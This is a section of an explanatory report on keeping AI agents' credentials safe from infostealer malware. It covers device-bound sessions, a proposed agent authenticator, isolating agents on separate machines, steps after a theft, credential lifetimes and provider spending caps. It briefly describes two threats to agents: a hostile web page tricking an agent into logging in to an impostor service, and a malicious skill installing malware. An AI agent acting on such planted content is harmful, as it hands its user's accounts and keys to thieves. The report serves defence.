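DBSC works only if the browser, the computer and the website all support it. Report URI, a service that helps websites monitor security problems, has offered it at every login since 1 September 2026. Three weeks later, 67.7% of the site's active sessions were using it (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). The rest presumably came from browsers or computers that didn't support it. Helme cautions that the site's users are mostly developers and security professionals, so the figure may differ on other sites.

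The rollout took just under four months from the first code in production, though Helme has published the code and expects other sites to need less time. Users didn't have to do anything. When a computer can't store the key securely, the site falls back to an ordinary session, so users aren't locked out but still face the old risk.

Chrome began rolling out DBSC on Windows with version 145 and on Macs with version 147, according to Helme. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that DBSC was on by default for users of Google's office software in Chrome on Windows. Corbado, which sells login software, lists Microsoft Edge 147 as supporting it. Mozilla opposes the proposal for Firefox, and Apple hasn't announced support in Safari.

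The web-hosting company Vercel began gradually rolling out Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in November. *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (Zorz, 2026) quotes its chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, as saying that applications connecting through OAuth had created many special cases. Vercel is also working on a substitute for browsers without DBSC, though Ubl says the substitute is less secure. Other sites may find DBSC easier to adopt once common tools include it. *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core* (Lock, 2026) describes a trial version for Microsoft's web-development framework.

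DBSC could have made the stolen Claude sessions of August much less useful if Anthropic's servers and the customers' browsers had supported it. It applies only to browser sessions, so it doesn't protect the API keys or OAuth tokens in an agent's own files. DPoP is a better fit for those, and Vercel plans to add it to its command-line tool. Until more services adopt it, most users can't bind an agent's credentials to one device, even if their hardware is capable of it.

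### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan, whose November 2026 paper lists the credentials that coding agents inherit from developers, proposes something like a passkey for agents. Using a passkey usually requires a fingerprint or a PIN each time, which doesn't suit an agent working alone. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would be a separate program that holds hardware-protected keys, with a different key for each agent and service.

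Carol would use her own passkey to sign a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do, where and until when. For example, it might let the agent push code to one repository until Friday. When the agent tried to push code, the software running it would read the service's address from the live connection. The language model couldn't choose the address, so a hostile web page couldn't trick it into logging in to an impostor. The authenticator would check the mandate and sign, and the service would issue a short-lived token tied to the agent's key. For riskier actions, such as publishing a software package, Carol would have to approve each one, for instance on her phone.

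Ganesan considers malware that runs under the same user account as the agent. The malware couldn't copy the hardware keys, and the authenticator wouldn't sign for programs it hadn't launched. But most desktop systems can't reliably prove which program is requesting a signature, so this check is weaker than the protection of the keys. Carol's approval would be a second barrier for risky actions, unless she had seen so many requests that she stopped reading them.

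The paper also criticises brokers because the secrets they hold are usually still bearer tokens, which a thief who gets into the broker can use anywhere. If Carol's laptop held a hardware-protected key instead, a thief who got into the laptop couldn't take the key away.

Nobody has built the full system, so its security and ease of use have not been measured. Ganesan judges that it would have blocked a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the developer tool Nx stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. That is plausible only if the services those developers used had accepted the new keys. For services that don't accept them, the authenticator could obtain an ordinary token through a broker, with weaker protection. The design builds on existing standards to make adoption easier, but it still needs many companies to cooperate.

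### A separate machine or account

Moving the whole agent to another machine removes its transcripts and memory files from the laptop, which none of the measures so far does. 1Password describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on a main laptop, then worried about how much it could reach. The customer moved it to a dedicated Mac mini and gave it its own email address and 1Password account, as if it were a new employee.

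Running an agent on a dedicated machine helps protect it from infostealers. If Carol downloads an infected game on her laptop, the malware can't simply copy the agent's files from a Mac mini in another room. Nobody needs to browse the web or install games on the Mac mini, so it should also be less likely to get infected. A malicious skill could still bring an infostealer onto it.

Suppose Carol's laptop has a 5% chance of infection each year and the dedicated machine has a 1% chance. Moving the agent's six credentials to the dedicated machine and deleting the copies on her laptop would cut her expected yearly loss from about $690 to about $140. But if the dedicated machine does get infected, the expected loss is still $13,770, because the agent has the same access as before. To reduce that figure, she would have to give the agent less access, for example to its own email address instead of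 her inbox, and to one repository instead of all of them.

Carol also needs a way to control the agent from her laptop. If she sends it instructions through a chat app that is signed in there, a thief who takes over that session could send instructions too. The separate machine protects the agent's keys from being copied, but it can't verify that an instruction from Carol's account came from her.

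Carol could run the agent in a separate standard user account on the same computer at no extra cost. Malware running under her own account normally can't read another user's private files, so this blocks the simplest kind of theft. The protection fails if the malware gets administrator rights, which some infostealers try to get by prompting for the computer's password. Carol would also have to set up any file sharing between the two accounts, and malware in either account could access a shared folder.

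A virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, mainly protects Carol's laptop from what happens inside the virtual machine. If the agent installs malware there, the malware shouldn't be able to read her ordinary files. But the virtual machine's disk is usually a large file on her laptop, and malware on the laptop may be able to read it. Many infostealers limit the size of the files they take, so they might leave the disk behind, but Carol can't rely on that. Encrypting the virtual disk helps when the virtual machine is off.

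A related criticism from OpenClaw is that putting a whole agent inside a virtual machine keeps the credentials together with the part that runs commands, so a malicious skill may reach both. OpenClaw can instead keep its gateway, which holds the credentials, on a trusted machine and run commands in a sandbox or on a temporary cloud machine. This combines separation with a broker. An infostealer that arrives through a skill then runs where there is little to steal, but one that reaches the gateway's machine still finds the stored credentials.

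Companies are starting to run agents this way. MintMCP, which sells tools for managing agents, cites Microsoft's advice to evaluate OpenClaw only in fully isolated environments. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) announces a version for organisations, with firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. Lin reports that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default. The software hadn't reached version 1.0 when it was announced in September. Lin recommended it for internal pilots, which OpenAI and Red Hat were already running.

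Isolation can slow an agent only slightly. In Maiti's system, an extra layer between each container and the operating system adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when the agent opens a connection. Reading files takes roughly 20 to 40% longer, but the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. For an individual, the bigger drawbacks are usually that they have to buy a second machine and keep it updated, and that the assistant can no longer open whatever file they are working on.

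### How the approaches compare against infostealers

The table assumes the agent no longer has plaintext copies of the credentials elsewhere. The infected machine is the one that runs the agent, except in the row marked "laptop infected".

| Approach | Would a copied file work elsewhere? | What stays exposed during the infection? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker in the same user account | Yes, if the malware can read the broker's store | The broker's keys and the agent's private data | Setup and unsupported services |
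| Broker on another machine | No, the agent has only placeholders | Requests the broker allows, and the agent's private data | A second system that holds many keys |
| Short-lived token, refresh token in the same place | Often for months | Everything the user approved | Little, where the service supports OAuth |
| Short-lived token, refresh token on another machine | Until it expires, often within an hour | Each new token, and the agent's private data | Depends on the other machine for renewal |
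| Device-bound session or token | No, apart from a short period for some cookies | Actions from the infected machine, and the agent's private data | Needs support from each service |
| Agent on a separate machine, laptop infected | The agent's files aren't there to copy | Whatever the laptop can tell the agent to do | A second machine to maintain |
| Agent on a separate machine, that machine infected | Yes, unless the user also limits or binds the credentials | Everything the agent can reach | As above |

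Carol can already put the agent on an old computer, give it its own accounts and cap its spending. For her cloud account and code host, short-lived tokens or a broker would further reduce the loss if that computer became infected. Device binding would protect even better against the resale of stolen logs, but she can't use it for an agent until the services the agent uses accept it.

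## What should users and providers do after a theft?

Changing passwords may not lock out a thief whose infostealer has copied an agent's files, because the files probably include session tokens, refresh tokens and API keys, many of which keep working after the change. The thief may also have transcripts, which nobody can revoke. Rubín therefore advises victims to end sessions, replace keys and work out what the thief could learn from the transcripts, all from a device the malware hasn't reached.

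### The order of work

Suppose Carol finds out on Tuesday that an infostealer copied her agent's files on Monday. The malware may still be running, so anything she types or creates on the laptop could go to the thief too, including the keys meant to replace the stolen ones. A sensible order would be:

1. Carol takes the laptop offline and switches to a clean device, such as her phone.
2. From the clean device, she secures her email account, because other services send password resets there, and then ends her sessions everywhere else.
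3. She revokes the tokens that her agent and other applications hold.
4. She deletes each API key and creates a new one only where she still needs it.
5. She checks the connected services for anything the thief left behind, such as an unfamiliar key, user or application.
6. She removes the malware from the laptop, or wipes the laptop and reinstalls everything, before she logs in to anything there or puts a new key on it.
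7. She reads the transcripts to see what they disclosed and whom she has to tell.

Security companies differ on whether users should clean the machine before ending sessions. Anthropic told its customers to remove the malware before anything else, and Arntz, of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, gives the same advice. Gridinsoft, another security company, advises people to log out of all Claude sessions from a clean device first, then isolate and scan their computers.

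Carol's list follows Gridinsoft's order, which puts securing accounts before cleaning the infected device. That order is better for anyone who has a clean device, because cleaning a laptop can take hours. After the October breaches at AI developer platforms, someone tested the stolen keys within half an hour. Anthropic's customers had less reason to hurry, since the company had already ended their stolen sessions when it wrote to them. Someone whose only computer is infected has to clean it first, or the malware may copy the new session too.

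Going offline first also protects against a rarer kind of malware that wipes data when someone revokes a stolen token. TeamPCP, the group that compromised LiteLLM, later spread such malware, according to Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights*. A thief who only wants to sell logs has little reason to wipe data, but a developer infected through a software package should disconnect the machine before revoking any credentials, so that the malware is less likely to detect the revocation.

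A scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a computer is clean. In Montti's account, the customer with the pirated game said that Windows Defender had missed the malware, but that Claude found and disabled it when asked to hunt for it on the infected computer. Another Reddit user, who claimed twenty years of experience in security testing, recommended wiping the machine anyway because such malware often leaves files it can use to restore itself. Wiping is safer, and it doesn't require opening a logged-in session on a machine that may still be infected.

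Before wiping the laptop, Carol should copy the agent's settings and transcripts to an external drive. They are the best record of what the thief may have taken, including any key she forgot to replace. She shouldn't restore the old skills, since the malware could have come from one of them.

Reading the transcripts comes last because it is slow and the stolen keys can keep costing money in the meantime, but it can still prevent harm. Carol's transcripts mention a known fault in her client's test database, which the client can fix once she reports it. If she finds a password she pasted into a conversation, she can change it.

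### How long a stolen credential keeps working

IntelFusions reports how long different credentials last, based on Wiz's study of stolen secrets. Temporary AWS tokens last between 1 and 12 hours, so a token sold days after the theft no longer works. But many company users reach AWS through single sign-on, and their computers keep a saved login that typically lasts up to 90 days. A thief can use this login to keep getting new temporary tokens, so the 12-hour limit does little good if the malware also took the saved login. A company can shorten the 90-day limit in its settings. Google Cloud's refresh tokens generally have no expiry date and work until an administrator revokes them.

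A login on Claude's website lasts 28 days, and any activity on the site restarts that period, according to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?*. A thief who opened a stolen session every few weeks could presumably keep it from expiring. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) reports that Claude Code's refresh token can likewise be used to get new access tokens until someone revokes it.

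| Stolen credential | How long it can work | How the owner ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary AWS token | 1 to 12 hours | It usually expires before a buyer tries it |
| AWS single sign-on login | Typically up to 90 days | Sign out of single sign-on, or have an administrator end the session |
| Google Cloud refresh token | Generally until revoked | Revoke it explicitly |
| Claude website session | 28 days from its last use | Log out of all devices in the account settings |
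| Claude Code login | Until revoked | Remove its token on the separate Claude Code settings page |
| API key | Usually until deleted | Delete it in the provider's console |

Someone who has pressed Claude's general log-out button, which covers browsers, phones and desktop apps, may overlook the separate page for Claude Code. ChatGPT has a similar gap. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* warns that its list of sessions leaves out connected apps and logins from Codex's command-line tool, so a Codex user could see nothing unfamiliar in the list while a stolen login is still in use. Logging out of all the listed sessions can also take up to 30 minutes.

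People who sign in to an agent through Google may have to end both their Google session and the agent's own session. In *Google Account session persists even after revoking all active sessions*, a user complains that Cursor kept working after they had ended every session in their Google account. With such logins, Google confirms who the user is, and the other service then often issues its own session, which Google may be unable to end.

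In *Unable to Remotely Sign Out All Antigravity Sessions*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reports that they changed their password and revoked the program's access but found no way to sign out all its existing sessions. The post doesn't show that those sessions still worked.

Removing an infected employee from a company's account may not disable every key that employee created. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, a key tied to a person stops working when the company removes that person, but an older type of key belongs to a workspace, a division of the company's account, and keeps working after its creator is removed. An administrator therefore has to delete those older keys individually.

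### What Anthropic's response could stop

After thieves hijacked some customers' Claude sessions in August, Anthropic signed those customers out, which stopped the stolen sessions from working. It also removed the customers' saved payment cards to prevent further purchases with them. Customers kept their plans for the period they had already paid for, and Anthropic warned that it might sign them out again if the misuse returned.

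Removing the cards mattered because a thief can spend more than a subscription's fixed allowance. Arntz explains that customers can buy extra usage credits in advance and choose whether to cap monthly spending. They can also turn on auto-reload, which buys more credits whenever the balance runs low. If it is on, a thief could trigger repeated purchases.

Anthropic couldn't remove the malware from its customers' computers, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* warns that malware still on a device may steal the next session. Anthropic also couldn't cancel the other logins the malware had stolen, so it told customers to secure their email accounts and change the passwords saved in their browsers. Zorz adds that they should sign out of their other online services and log in again once the malware is gone.

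The response also came after the misuse had begun. Anthropic told customers that its systems had detected the activity on their accounts, and that their computers might have been infected "for some time". Heavy use of an idle customer's account is relatively easy to notice, but a thief who opened a session once to read old conversations would leave much less evidence.

Zorz expects criminals to imitate Anthropic's emails. Anthropic's real message told customers that they had been signed out and needed to add their card again, which is what a phishing email would ask for. Customers are safer if they ignore links in these emails and go to the website themselves.

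### Spending caps

The three largest American model providers all let customers cap spending on an API key, though the details vary. Anthropic offers monthly caps for each workspace, so Carol could put her agent's key in its own workspace with a $50 limit. Anthropic offers caps for individual users only in the workspace it creates for Claude Code.

OpenAI lets customers limit monthly spending for a whole organisation or for one project. Customers have to turn on enforcement, because a spending alert alone doesn't stop requests, as OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains. When OpenAI introduced project caps in May 2024, requests over the limit failed, according to Willison (2024), but a later post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, complains that budgets had become mere alerts. Torii, a software-management company, dates the return of enforceable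 caps to 22 July 2026. Anyone who set a budget before then should check whether it is now enforced.

Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* announces monthly spending caps for each project, which take effect about ten minutes after the project reaches its limit. The three developers in Mexico who reported an $82,000 Gemini bill were losing about $285 every ten minutes, so the delay would have cost them a small fraction of the total. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes another version that also covers some other Google services, but each cap applies to only one service in one project.

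Google also limits monthly spending on each billing account according to how much the customer has paid so far. In the copy of its billing page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) published in June, the limits are $250 for new paying customers, $2,000 once they have paid $100, and between $20,000 and more than $100,000 once they have paid $1,000, with short waiting periods. Someone who spends a steady $180 a month passes $1,000 in the sixth month, and their limit then rises at least tenfold. Long-standing small customers therefore have the most reason to set a lower cap themselves.

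A spending cap limits the bill but doesn't revoke the thief's access to the key. If a thief uses up Carol's $50, her own agent stops working until she raises the limit or a new month begins. The thief can then spend another $50 in the new month unless she has deleted the key. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt a company's running products, which probably explains why some businesses prefer alerts.

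### Address restrictions and detection

OpenAI can reject API requests from outside a list of approved network addresses, even if they carry a valid key. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* recommends this for systems with fixed addresses. It suits a server better than a freelancer who moves between home and cafés. The list doesn't cover website sign-ins, but OpenAI has a separate one for companies' ChatGPT workspaces. Anthropic offers address restrictions only on its Enterprise plans, according to *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*, so Carol couldn't use them.

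Providers can also watch for sessions whose network address or device suddenly changes. Okta sells a service that rechecks a session after such a change and lets an administrator sign the user out of many applications at once. Honest users change networks too, so a strict rule would keep interrupting them, while a lenient one would miss thieves who disguise their location and browser.

Users can do some of this checking themselves. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* explains that Claude lists each session's browser, approximate location and last use, and that users can end any session they don't recognise. A thief connecting from the victim's own city might not stand out. OpenAI can show usage separately for each API key, so if Carol's agent has its own key, she can compare that key's usage with what the agent did.

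Some stolen keys are easy for a provider to find. According to Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices*, GitHub searches public code for Claude keys and notifies Anthropic, which deactivates them automatically. Providers could also search the stealer logs that criminals give away and deactivate any keys they find there. The free batch that Okta studied still contained working AI keys.

### Who pays for a thief's usage?

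The owner of a stolen API key generally has to pay for its use unless the provider agrees to a refund. Anthropic compares a key to a credit card number and warns that anyone who uses it will "incur charges on your behalf". US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but Anthropic's guidance includes no similar limit for API keys.

Google holds customers responsible for whatever a thief spends before a cap takes effect. Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the most a customer can afford. The bill may keep rising for a while even after the customer deletes the keys. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after they deleted every key. Late reporting of earlier usage could explain the increase.

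OpenAI's *How can I report fraud or suspicious activity* asks people who report fraud to state how much they were overcharged, so OpenAI presumably considers refunds case by case. A provider may absorb such a loss, as Anthropic did when it refunded extra subscription charges from the hijacked sessions. But those refunds don't commit Anthropic to repaying someone whose stolen API key was used to run up a large bill.

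Owners arguably should pay for the charges after a theft, because they decide where to store a key and how much it can spend. But only the provider can enforce a spending cap instantly or spot a sudden change in usage across its customers. A reasonable split would have owners pay up to the cap they set and providers cover anything beyond it. Google's terms make the customer pay the excess, which weakens Google's incentive to enforce caps faster.

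### Action against infostealer operators

Police can reduce the number of new thefts, but in 2025 the reduction was temporary. SOCRadar's count of compromised AI and developer accounts fell after the Lumma takedown in May, but had mostly returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. If the count had stayed at its first-quarter level, SOCRadar would have counted roughly 500,000 more accounts in the third and fourth quarters. The takedown's benefit was substantial, even if part of the fall had other causes.

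Anthropic and Wiz both report that Lumma was still in use in 2026. Criminals can rent an infostealer for as little as a few hundred dollars a month, according to IntelFusions, so a customer who loses one supplier can cheaply switch to another. The markets have also proved replaceable, since Russian Market succeeded after the seizure of Genesis Market.

Arresting the people who buy logs can take years. Connor Moucka pleaded guilty about two years after the Snowflake breaches. Even after an arrest or takedown, credentials in logs that criminals have already copied and resold keep working until they expire or the owner or provider revokes them.
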